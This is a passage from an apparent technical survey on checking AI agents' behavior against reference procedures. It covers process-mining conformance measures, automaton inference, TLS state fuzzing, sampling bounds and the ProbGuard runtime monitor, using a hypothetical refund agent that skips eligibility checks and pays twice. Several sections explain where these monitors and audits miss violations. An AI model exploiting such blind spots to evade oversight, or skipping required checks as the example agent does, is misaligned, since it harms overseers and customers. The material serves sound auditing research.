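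Weights can also change which error appears in the alignment. In the run LCRDN, the agent pays a refund and then declines the request. With equal weights, treating either the refund or the refusal as the extra step gives the same total. If an unauthorized refund instead has a weight of 10, then in the alignment with the lowest total, the refund counts as a correct step and the refusal as superfluous. Because an alignment always minimizes total weight, a high weight on a serious error can keep that error out of the report.

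A separate rate for each rule avoids the averaging problem. *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines* (Leonardi, Montani and colleagues, 2026) compared 463 stroke patients' hospital records with 50 rules from a medical guideline. The result for each patient and rule was conformant, not conformant or not applicable. If we do the same for the refund agent, the 28 refusals no longer raise the rates. "Check before paying" applies to 72 runs and holds in 64 of them, or 89%, and "pay at most once" holds in 70 of the 72.

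### Precision

Fitness alone is easy to maximize. In a flower model, the transitions surround a single place like petals, and each one removes the token and puts it straight back, so any activity can occur at any time. Token replay never finds a missing token, and every trace aligns with the model without deviations. The model therefore has perfect fitness on any log that uses its labels, even the log of an agent that only ever paid refunds.

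Precision is the share of the behavior allowed by a model that appears in the log. The refund procedure allows two traces and both occur, so counting traces gives a precision of 1. Counting traces fails for any model with a loop, because such a model allows infinitely many traces.

Escaping-edges precision solves this by looking one step ahead. At each point that the log reaches, the software counts which activities the model allows next and which of them ever occurred there. An activity that is allowed but never observed is an escaping edge. Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, describe one version that weights each point by the number of events that occurred there. For the flower model with the refund agent's five labels, the calculation is:

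| Events so far | Events that occurred next | Activities observed next | Activities allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| L | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| LC | 92 | 2 | 5 |
| LCR | 64 | 2 | 5 |
| LCD, LR or LCRR | 38 | 1 | 5 |

Multiplying each count of activities by the number of events gives 650 observed out of 1,970 allowed, so the flower model has a precision of 0.33, compared with 1 for the refund procedure.

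In an audit, low precision can mean that the agent uses only part of what the procedure allows. An agent that checks every order and then always pays has a fitness of 1 but a precision of 0.8, because the procedure also allows a refusal after every check and the agent never refuses. A short log can also lower precision.

High precision is no evidence that the agent followed the procedure. Before it computes precision, the software replaces each faulty trace with the closest permitted trace, so LRN becomes LCRN and counts as a run with a check. An agent that never ran a check, but sometimes paid and sometimes declined, would get a precision of 1.

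### Unit earth movers' conformance

None of the scores so far reflects that the agent paid 72% of customers instead of 60%. *Stochastic Process Mining* (Leemans, van der Aalst and colleagues) states that conformance measures typically count how often traces occur in the log but ignore how probable they are under the model. If the reference model includes probabilities, as the refund Markov chain does, other measures can compare its distribution over traces with the log's.

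Unit earth movers' conformance is the simplest of these. Leemans, Maggi and Montali (2023), in *Enjoy the Silence*, give the formula

1 − Σ max(L(σ) − P(σ), 0)

where the sum runs over the traces σ in the log, L(σ) is a trace's share of the log and P(σ) is its probability in the model. For the refund log, this sum equals the trace distance of 0.12 from the reference, so the score is 0.88.

Computing the trace distance between two models can be very hard, but comparing a log with a model is usually manageable because it requires the model's probability only for the traces in the log. Silent transitions complicate the calculation because one trace can correspond to infinitely many paths through the model. Leemans and colleagues give a small net in which a silent loop can run any number of times before the visible event. Adding the probabilities of all the paths gives the trace a probability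 of ½ + ½ × ¼ + ½ × (¼)² + … = ⅔. Their method computes such sums exactly by solving a system of linear equations. On most of the real logs they tested, computing the score took at most a few seconds, but on one hospital log it took up to half an hour or ran out of memory at 40 gigabytes.

Like the trace distance, the score treats all differences between traces as equally large. It can also fall below 1 by chance. Over 100 runs, an agent that followed the Markov chain exactly would score about 0.96 on average, because its share of refunds would rarely be exactly 60%.

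When the model allows many different traces, the score can be near zero even for an agent that follows the model perfectly. For example, if a procedure allows a million equally likely traces, 100 logged runs from such an agent would probably all be different. Each would make up 1% of the log, far more than its probability of one in a million, and the agent would score about 0.0001. The measure is therefore unsuitable for agents whose long runs rarely repeat, unless the abstraction function reduces them to a small number of traces.

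### Earth movers' conformance

*Earth Movers' Stochastic Conformance Checking* (Leemans, Syring and van der Aalst) proposed a measure that gives partial credit for similar traces. The measure uses the same kind of transport calculation as the bisimulation metric, but moves probability between whole traces instead of states.

The cost of a move depends on how much the two traces differ. A common choice is the normalized edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one trace into the other, divided by the length of the longer trace. LCRN and LCDN differ by one substitution, so their distance is 1/4. For the refund log, one cheapest plan is:

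| From the log | To the model | Share moved | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRN | LCRN | 0.08 | 1/4 | 0.020 |
| LCRRN | LCDN | 0.02 | 2/5 | 0.008 |
| LCRN | LCDN | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.025 |

The total cost is 0.053, so earth movers' conformance is 0.947. The last row is there because the log still has too many refunds after the unchecked ones are matched to checked ones.

Partial credit makes the score more stable on logs with many similar traces, but it also lets different faults produce the same score. An agent that checked every order and refunded about 81% of them would also score 0.947, even though the shop might consider that agent generous and the real one negligent.

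The measure also takes a lot of computation. Leemans and colleagues had to compare each log with a sample of up to 50,000 traces from the model, and some calculations took as long as a day.

### Entropic relevance

*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) measures how well a model would compress the log. If the model assigns probability p to a trace, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record it, so likelier traces need fewer bits. If the model does not allow the trace, a fallback code records it one event at a time. With k possible labels and a trace of n events, the fallback needs (1 + n) × log₂(1 + k) bits, where the extra 1 in each factor allows for an end marker.

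The code must also indicate which method it used for each trace. If the model allows a share ρ of the runs, this selector costs −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per run on average. The refund log has ρ = 0.9 and k = 5:

| Item | Share of runs | Bits per run | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCRN | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.457 |
| LCDN | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.370 |
| LRN | 0.08 | 10.34 | 0.827 |
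| LCRRN | 0.02 | 15.51 | 0.310 |
| Selector | | 0.47 | 0.469 |

Entropic relevance is the total, 2.43 bits per run, and lower is better. The ten faulty runs account for nearly half of it, even without counting the selector bits. The double payment takes more bits to encode than the missing check only because its trace is longer.

Scores are in bits per trace and have no fixed scale from 0 to 1. Polyvyanyy and colleagues report about 2.5 bits per trace for a log of traffic fines and about 30 for a log of sepsis patients, whose treatment varied much more. Computation time grows in proportion to the size of the log and averaged 0.47 seconds on a laptop for a log with 984,613 events.

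The measure works well for comparing several models on one log, but it can mislead an auditor who compares several agents with one model. An agent that followed the refund Markov chain exactly, as the shop intended, would need 0.97 bits per run. An agent that checked every order and always paid would get a better score, 0.74 bits, because its log would contain only the model's most likely trace.

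Subtracting the log's entropy, which is the smallest average number of bits any model could achieve on that log, corrects this. The corrected figure is zero for the agent that follows the chain, 0.74 for the one that always pays and 1.09 for the real refund agent.

### Stochastic alignments

The distribution scores describe a whole log, so they cannot tell an auditor what went wrong in a particular run. Ordinary alignments can, but they ignore probabilities and may match a run to a path that the model makes extremely unlikely. Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (2025), in *Stochastic Alignments*, look for a path that is both close to the observed trace and reasonably likely. For a path with probability p that differs from the trace by d log or model moves, they minimize

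(log₁₀(d + 1))^α × (1 − log₁₀ p)^(1−α)

The analyst chooses α between 0 and 1. At 1, only the number of deviations matters, as in an ordinary alignment, and at 0, only the probability of the path matters.

In their small example, the observed trace is adc, and the model allows three paths:

| Model path | Probability | Deviations from adc | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
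| ac | 0.010 | 1 | 3.000 | 0.950 | 0.301 |
| bdc | 0.396 | 2 | 1.402 | 0.818 | 0.477 |
| bcd | 0.594 | 4 | 1.226 | 0.926 | 0.699 |

Each setting selects a different path, so the choice of α determines which errors the auditor sees.

Li and colleagues also examined a business trip for which the administration had approved neither the employee's permit nor the expense declaration. The ordinary alignment identified these two omissions and treated the recorded end of the trip as an extra event, giving three deviations, but its path had a probability of only 0.32%. With α = 0.5, the method chose a path with four deviations and a probability of 7.23%. This path placed the end of the trip before the expense declaration, showing that the employee had claimed expenses too early.

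The probabilities in that case came from a model built from other travel permits. A likely path was therefore one that employees often took, not necessarily one preferred under the rules. Similarly, if an auditor estimates the probabilities from an AI agent's own past runs, a common violation can become a likely path.

Stochastic alignments add little for the faulty traces in the refund log. LCRN is the closest permitted trace to LRN and also the most likely one, so every α gives the same answer. The method would matter for LN, a run with no check and no decision. LCRN and LCDN are equally close to LN, and any α below 1 selects LCRN because refunds are more common. The report would list a missing refund, although the log contains no evidence that the customer should have received one. At α = 0, the method would match even a correct refusal to LCRN.

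In tests on 1,040 pairs of models and traces, most alignments took less than ten seconds and none took more than 20.

### Testing the measures against axioms

Several of the oddities above, such as a score that changes when someone redraws the model, violate requirements that seem obvious. In 2018, van der Aalst stated such requirements as 21 "conformance propositions". Two apply to every measure, five to fitness, six to precision and eight to generalization, which is the chance that future runs will fit the model. Syring and colleagues regard twelve of them as widely accepted and nine as debatable. They then checked existing measures against the propositions, either proving that a proposition holds for a measure or finding a counterexample.

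Seven fitness measures gave these results:

| Measure | Always gives the same result | Does not depend on how the model is drawn | Allowing more behavior never lowers fitness | Adding faulty runs never raises fitness | A fully conforming log scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal footprint | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Token replay | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
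| Behavioral recall | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Projected recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continued parsing | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Eigenvalue recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven also satisfy the two remaining fitness propositions, which state that adding conforming runs never lowers fitness and that duplicating the whole log does not change it. The causal footprint compares tables of which activities can follow which, so its score also depends on permitted behavior that the log lacks. In one example, a perfectly conforming log scores 0.72.

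Alignment fails only one proposition. In the refund agent example, a log with a single LRN run has a fitness of 0.857. If the agent then makes a double payment, the fitness of the two runs together rises to 0.875, because the new run has one error among more events. Syring and colleagues list this proposition as debatable, since it is reasonable for an average to rise when a less faulty run is added to a more faulty one. But for an auditor who tracks an agent over time, fitness can improve while violations accumulate.

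Precision measures did worse. Tax and colleagues had already proposed five axioms for precision in 2017, and none of the measures they examined satisfied all five. For example, under escaping-edges precision, two drawings of the same flower model, which allows any behavior, scored 0.33 and 0.52 on the same log. A stricter model, which required every run to start with a particular activity, scored 0.44, lower than one of the flower model drawings. In another case, adding one more permitted trace to a log lowered precision from 0.75 to 0.71, though the log now covered more of the model.

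In the later evaluation by Syring and colleagues, escaping-edges precision failed seven of the eight applicable propositions when it used one arbitrary alignment per trace, and six when it used all optimal alignments. Simple trace counting failed only one, because its result is undefined for models with infinitely many traces. Anti-alignment precision, which searches for the permitted run that differs most from the log, failed two because adding conforming runs can lower it and adding faulty runs can change it. All three generalization measures failed at least five of the ten applicable propositions.

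Eigenvalue recall and eigenvalue precision passed every test. They work like trace counting, but replace the number of traces with a quantity, computed from an automaton, that stays finite even when the model has loops. They are not necessarily the best choice for an audit, however, because they ignore how often each trace occurs. The refund agent would get the same score whether it skipped the check in eight runs or in 8,000.

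The axioms also do not cover two important cases. Tax's thesis, *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), sets no precision axioms for logs that contain violations, because researchers did not agree on how precision should behave on such logs. Auditors care most about these logs. The 21 propositions treat a model as a set of allowed traces without probabilities, so they do not test how earth movers' conformance or entropic relevance handles the 60% refund rate.

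### Choosing a measure

All the measures here compare recorded traces, so none can distinguish an agent that decides before the check from one that decides after it if both produce the same log. The table lists each measure's main strengths and limits and its result for the refund log.

| Measure | Refund log | Detects | Misses | Cost to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conforming runs | 0.90 | How many runs contain any violation | Number and severity of errors within a run | Very low |
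| Token replay | 0.980 | Where steps are missing or extra | Some later errors in a faulty run; result depends on the drawing | Low |
| Alignment fitness | 0.987 | The smallest set of missing and extra steps | Severity, unless weighted; rare errors in long runs | Moderate; high for models with many parallel tasks |
| Escaping-edges precision | 1 | Permitted steps that never occur | Violations, which it repairs before counting | An alignment for each distinct trace |
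| Unit earth movers' conformance | 0.88 | Wrong frequencies and forbidden traces | How similar two traces are; unreliable if traces rarely repeat | Usually seconds |
| Earth movers' conformance | 0.947 | Wrong frequencies, with credit for similar traces | Which fault caused the difference | Up to a day |
| Entropic relevance | 2.43 bits | Unlikely and forbidden traces | Overuse of the most likely trace | Under a second for almost a million events |
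| Stochastic alignment | One result per run | A likely explanation for a single faulty run | Wrong frequencies across the log | Up to 20 seconds per run |

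## Inferring a model from observed runs: algorithms and limits

Measures such as the bisimulation metric need a model of the agent's behavior, but an agent built on a language model does not come with one. An analyst can infer this model from runs in two ways. In passive learning, an algorithm builds the model from an existing log. In active learning, the algorithm sends inputs to the agent and uses the responses to choose the next inputs.

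### Passive learning with Alergia

Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, infers a probabilistic automaton from a log. It first arranges the log as a prefix tree, with one node for every sequence of events that began at least one run. The refund log gives eleven nodes:

| Node | Runs | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | L 100 |
| L | 100 | C 92, R 8 |
| LC | 92 | R 64, D 28 |
| LR | 8 | N 8 |
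| LCR | 64 | N 62, R 2 |
| LCD | 28 | N 28 |
| LCRR | 2 | N 2 |
| LRN, LCRN, LCDN, LCRRN | 100 in total | End of run |

The tree reproduces the log exactly and allows nothing else. To generalize, Alergia merges nodes whose futures are statistically compatible. Suppose the runs reached two nodes n₁ and n₂ times, and a certain event came next f₁ and f₂ times. The nodes pass the test for that event if

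|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The analyst chooses α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α causes more merging. To be merged, nodes must pass the test for every possible next event, as must the nodes that follow them, all the way down the tree. A later version also requires merged nodes to end in the same event. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes this version step by step.

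In the refund tree, a second refund followed LCR in 2 of 64 runs and LR in 0 of 8, a difference of 0.03. With α = 0.05 the margin is 0.65, so the two nodes merge, and LCRR joins them. Finally, Alergia divides each count by the total for its node. The merged refund node has 74 visits, of which 72 led to N (97.3%) and 2 led back to R (2.7%).

The result has one state per activity and the same loop as the crude model described earlier. It gives a probability of about 0.2% to an unchecked double refund, which no run contained. The merge is poorly supported, because with only eight visits to LR the test would have accepted any difference below 65 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of three points would take about 8,200 visits to each node.

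An analyst can use domain knowledge to prevent some bad merges. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) does this for a car alarm by assuming that each model state corresponds to one physical state of the locks and doors. For the refund agent, a similar rule could prevent states with a completed check from being merged with states without one. Alergia can also merge too little. *FlexFringe* (2022) explains that Alergia tests each pair of nodes separately, which can block justified merges and leave the model too large. A newer likelihood-ratio test evaluates the whole merge at once.

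Alergia also assumes that the events so far determine the current state. Otherwise, the algorithm can learn only a deterministic approximation, often with more states, as *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) notes for a version that handles inputs. Agent Q breaks this assumption because it decides before the eligibility check. Given a long log from Q, Alergia would return the model of agent P, which decides after it. The bisimulation distance between the learned model and P would be close to zero, although the distance between Q and P is 0.48.

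For simple questions, direct sampling may work better than inferring a model. It estimates how often a property holds by running the system and counting. Wang and colleagues found it significantly more accurate than learned models given the same amount of time. The learned models worked well for systems with few states, such as random models with eight, but could be far off for larger ones. When the property was very rare, they estimated its probability as zero because no sampled run contained it. Wang and colleagues still see a use for learned models when a system cannot be restarted many times, or when a question concerns runs of unlimited length.

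### Active learning with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm learns an automaton using two of the query types described in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). A membership query tests whether the system accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a hypothesized automaton matches the system and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the two differ.

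Consider again the payment program that lets a refund through only after an eligibility check, and only once. The learner can send it two calls, C for a check and R for a refund, and a sequence counts as accepted if every call in it goes through. C alone succeeds and R alone fails, so the first hypothesis is that refunds never succeed. CR is a counterexample. Since R works after C but not at the start, these must be different states. Further queries show that R fails after CR even if another check comes first, so CR leads to yet another state. The answers fill a table:

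| Calls so far | Accepted as is | Accepted with R added | Accepted with C and R added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CR | Yes | No | No |
| R | No | No | No |

Each distinct row is a state, and these four states describe the program completely. In general, L* needs no more equivalence queries than the smallest correct automaton has states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

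No real system can answer an equivalence query, so testers search for counterexamples instead. They can try random sequences. If a hypothesis is wrong on at least 1% of them, the chance that 300 random tests all miss the error is below 5%. Testers can also use the W-method, a systematic set of tests guaranteed to find any error if the system has no more states than an assumed limit.

L* also requires a system to respond the same way to the same inputs every time, which AI agents rarely do. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to neural language models by treating probabilities within a set tolerance as equal.

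### The precedent in network security

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange messages in a prescribed order to agree on encryption keys. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, used a modified version of L* to infer automata from nine implementations. They found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's Secure Socket Extension.

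The Java flaw resembles the refund agent's missing check. The client must send a ChangeCipherSpec message before it sends encrypted data. The inferred automaton had a second path to data exchange that omitted this message, and on that path the server accepted unencrypted data from the client. Learning the nine-state automaton took 41 minutes, 584 membership queries and 2,458 tests for counterexamples.

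In GnuTLS, a heartbeat message sent during the handshake erased the server's record of earlier messages, which the server needed to detect tampering. After the developers fixed this, the automaton shrank from twelve states to seven. In OpenSSL, an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made both sides use the same keys.

Each of the nine implementations produced a different automaton. De Ruiter and Poll compared them with the standard by hand, because the standard describes TLS in prose and leaves much of the error handling open. They looked for extra states and unexpected paths to the exchange of data, then investigated whether an attacker could exploit them. They suggested that the simplest automaton, from RSA BSAFE for Java, could serve as a reference for automatic comparison. According to de Ruiter and Poll, a parallel study by Beurdouche and colleagues, *A Messy State of the Union*,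 started from a handmade reference automaton instead. It independently found the same Java flaw.

Maehren, Erinola and colleagues automated more of the comparison in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (2025). They started with 7,337 internet domains and obtained 1,304 automata. Their software compared each automaton with a list of permitted message sequences and flagged places where a connection left a permitted sequence without ending, or later returned to one. Eleven domains let an attacker bypass the handshake's protection against tampering, and two had a flaw in handling encrypted data.

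Some servers gave different answers to the same query, for example because several machines running different software shared the work. Maehren and colleagues repeated such queries seven times and kept the most common answer. Doing the same for an AI agent would be a mistake, because its randomness is part of its policy. A majority vote would discard the refund agent's unchecked payments, which occur in only 8% of runs.

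Active learning also misses faults that appear only after a long sequence of inputs. De Ruiter and Poll note that their method would not find a backdoor that opens after the same message arrives 100 times. More kinds of input make the search harder. In the experiments in *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn*, larger and more realistic input sets kept existing black-box methods from finishing. A language model accepts any text, so a tester must first reduce its possible inputs to a small set.

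### Gold's theorem

A passive log contains only sequences that occurred, so it provides only positive examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that positive examples alone are not enough to identify a language (a set of permitted sequences) if the possibilities include every finite language and at least one infinite one. The class of languages that finite automata can describe meets this condition. A learner identifies a language if it eventually settles permanently on a correct answer, given a log in which every permitted sequence appears sooner or later.

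Suppose an agent may repeat the eligibility check before it declines, and we want to know whether the number of repetitions is limited. We give runs with one check to a learning algorithm until it settles on a limit of one. Then we add runs with two checks until it settles on two, and so on. If the algorithm correctly identifies every finite limit, this procedure makes it change its answer forever, so it never identifies the agent that has no limit. If it instead concludes at some point that there is no limit, it will be wrong about an agent whose limit is the highest number seen so far.

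Random sampling avoids this result, because a trace's absence from a large random sample is evidence that the trace is rare. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) presents algorithms that use a random sample to identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic automaton that generates the sampled distribution. The number of samples required can still be very large. Weiss and colleagues cite an earlier method that requires about 13 million samples to learn a probabilistic automaton with two states and two symbols.

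### The rule of three

A sample of runs with no violations puts an upper bound on how often violations occur. If each run independently contains a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). For 300 runs the bound is about 1%, so an agent that broke the rule in more than 1% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of showing no violations in the sample.

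A shop with 10,000 refunds a day could still have up to 100 violations a day under this 1% bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single violation in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%. If an auditor wants 95% confidence that the bounds for 50 rules all hold at once, 300 clean runs per rule give a bound of 2.3% for each rule.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Repeating each of ten requests thirty times provides less evidence than requests from 300 different customers. Only runs in which the rule applies count, so for "check before paying" the auditor needs 300 refunds, not just 300 requests.

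### Which distances simulation can estimate

The rule of three bounds the rate of one kind of violation. Estimating a distance between two systems is harder, because a distance takes the largest difference over many possible properties. In *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016) asked which distances an algorithm can estimate from finite runs, given a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The algorithm may request any number of runs of any finite length, but it must eventually stop and give an interval of the requested width that contains the true distance with the requested confidence.

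| The distance is the largest difference in the probability of | Can simulation estimate it? |
|---|---|
| Any set of infinite traces (total variation distance) | No |
| Any formula of linear temporal logic | No |
| Any property that a deterministic automaton of unlimited size can check | No |
| One finite sequence of events at the start of a run | Yes |
| One infinite trace | Yes |
| Any property that a deterministic automaton with at most k states can check | Yes |

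The proof for total variation distance uses two coins, each tossed forever. If both are fair, the distance is 0, but the slightest bias in one raises it to 1, as it does the bisimulation distance. An algorithm comparing two fair coins must stop after finitely many tosses and report a distance near 0. If one coin had a small enough bias, the same tosses would be almost as likely, so the algorithm would often report a distance near 0 when the correct distance is 1.

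This impossibility disappears if the transition probabilities have limited precision, such as two decimal places, because with enough runs the algorithm can round its estimates to the exact values and use the resulting models to calculate the distance. However, nothing suggests that a language model's probabilities have such limited precision.

Fixing a maximum trace length also removes the impossibility, since only finitely many traces remain, but the number of runs needed may still be too large. Six labels and ten steps give about 60 million possible traces, and in the worst case the number of runs needed rises almost in proportion to the number of traces. An auditor can avoid this by choosing a short list of properties in advance and estimating each one separately. Daca and colleagues point out that ordinary runs are not enough to estimate bisimulation distances, because the tester must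 be able to save the system's state and restart from it.

### ProbGuard's guarantee and experiments

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) infers a Markov chain from an agent's traces and uses it to predict violations. Each state is a combination of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. During a run, the software calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the software stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

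ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each state followed another and adding one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle. In the refund log, if C, R and D were all possible after a lookup, D would get a probability of 1/103 even though it never followed a lookup. Without this smoothing, a short log would make every unseen transition look impossible.

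The sample-size guarantee has two parameters, an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true value. To achieve this, the software collects traces until the number of visits to each state i is at least

(1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2m/δ) · [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − pᵢⱼ| − ⅔ε)²]

m is the number of states, and pᵢⱼ is the observed share of moves from state i to state j. B measures how much small errors in single transitions can affect the long-run result. With eight states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the requirement is at most about 350 visits to each state. With B = 10, the requirement is 100 times as large.

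For the household tasks, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated that the guarantee requires between 530 and 100,000 traces. For self-driving cars, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because a car stays in the same abstract state at more than 99.9% of time steps. They therefore dropped the smoothing and accepted a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property the monitor checks and requires 185 to 1,016 traces. Even then, ε = 0.1 is a wide margin, since the true risk of a violation could be anywhere from 0 to 15% when the chain predicts 5%.

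The experiments used only 30 traces per task or driving scenario, so neither guarantee applies to their results. For household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report:

| Response to predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
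| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings gave a better balance, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. The monitor predicted every violation in seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, and the shortest would be useless to a driver. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so an alarm did not distinguish safe driving from dangerous driving.

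### Three sources of measured divergence

When an inferred model differs from the reference, the cause may be the system, the inference, or the abstraction function. The TLS study contains examples of each. The extra states in GnuTLS came from a real bug, which de Ruiter and Poll traced to the code. The formally verified implementation miTLS at first seemed to respond at random because the test software did not wait long enough for its replies. In OpenSSL, a second opening message appeared to lead to a dead end because OpenSSL and the test software that translated abstract labels into real messages kept different records of the handshake.

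To measure inference error, an analyst can generate artificial logs from the reference model, each as long as the real one, and run them through the same procedure. Any distance from the reference is then inference error. For 100 runs of the refund procedure, sampling alone accounts for the average trace distance of about 0.04 noted earlier, and a distance of 0.12 or more appears by chance only about 2% of the time. Chance cannot explain LRN or LCRRN, because the reference never produces them. Merging also adds error, and the Alergia model above is at a trace distance of about 0.005 from the log it was inferred from.

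The analyst can test the abstraction function by relabeling the same records and repeating the comparison. Suppose the eight LRN runs did contain an eligibility check, made with a second tool that the abstraction function ignored. Correcting the labels turns these runs into LCRN and reduces the number of faulty runs from ten to two. The trace distance from the reference remains 0.12, because the agent still refuses too few customers. An auditor who looked only at the distance would not notice the labeling error.

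Abstraction can also hide a real difference. If the analyst replaces two labels with one in both the log and the reference, the trace distance can shrink but cannot grow, because every set of coarse traces corresponds to a set of detailed ones. A small distance under coarse labels is therefore weak evidence of conformance, and collecting more runs does not help. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from limited sampling but not from a poor choice of states. If the state after a refund does not record whether a check took place, even a million traces will not show whether unchecked refunds are more likely to be paid twice.

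## Experiments in which the correct automaton is known

Researchers can narrow down the source of a measured divergence by training a model on sequences from a known automaton. The labels and the reference are then exact, so any measured divergence must come from the trained model or from the test.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each taxi ride is a trace that begins with the origin and destination, continues with compass directions such as N or SW, and finishes with an end marker. A direction is valid if a street leads that way from the current intersection, and the end marker is valid only at the destination. Because the valid next steps depend on both the taxi's position and its destination, the automaton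 has about 21 million states.

They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One training set contained shortest routes. Another contained "noisy" shortest routes, computed after random changes to the street lengths, and the largest contained 91 million random walks. The models had the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and at most 1.5 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

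They say a model recovers the automaton if it can generate every valid sequence and no others, which is trace equivalence without probabilities. Since a trained network gives every token some probability, they treated a token as allowed only if its probability was above 1%. The same threshold would hide rare faults in an agent. A refund agent that paid again after one in every 200 refunds (0.5%) would count as never paying twice.

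### Why valid next steps are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if the next tokens it allows are correct after every possible sequence. A model that is correct after almost every sequence may have recovered much less. In their version of Connect-4, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks columns at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has learned nothing about the board.

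The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two states in an automaton with no redundant states differ in which sequences can follow them. The difference may appear only after several steps, so such a test can miss it.

The payment program from the previous section is a small example. It allows only one refund (R), and only after a check (C). C is the only valid call both before any check and after a refund, so testing only the next call cannot distinguish these two states. But CR is valid before any check and invalid after a refund. Sequences that are valid from both states, such as C and CC, form the Myhill–Nerode interior. The boundary contains the sequences that are valid from one state and become invalid from the other only at their last event, which here are CR, CCR, CCCR and so on.

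Vafa and colleagues built two metrics on this boundary:

- **Distinction** starts from two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also allows after one sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that truly separates the states.
- **Compression** starts from two sequences that lead to the same state, so nothing should separate them. The score for a pair is 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both and 0 if it does not.

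Suppose a model of the payment program treats "already refunded" as "not yet checked". After another check, it would allow a second refund. Its distinction recall for these two states would be zero. Another model might allow a refund after one check but not after two. It would fail on compression, because C and CC lead to the same state.

### Scores and forced detours

The taxi models had excellent scores on the two tests earlier researchers had used. The first measures how often a model's top prediction is a valid next step. The second uses a state probe, a simple classifier that predicts the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activations.

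| Training data | Valid next step | State probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly, but it failed half of the compression tests. It was trained on about 30 times as many sequences as the shortest-route model and had many more parameters, so its advantage may not come entirely from the variety of its routes. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the model trained on noisy routes was just as large and had the lowest compression score.

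To find out whether these errors matter in use, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's chosen directions with other valid ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid when the replacements were random:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
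| Noisy shortest routes | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

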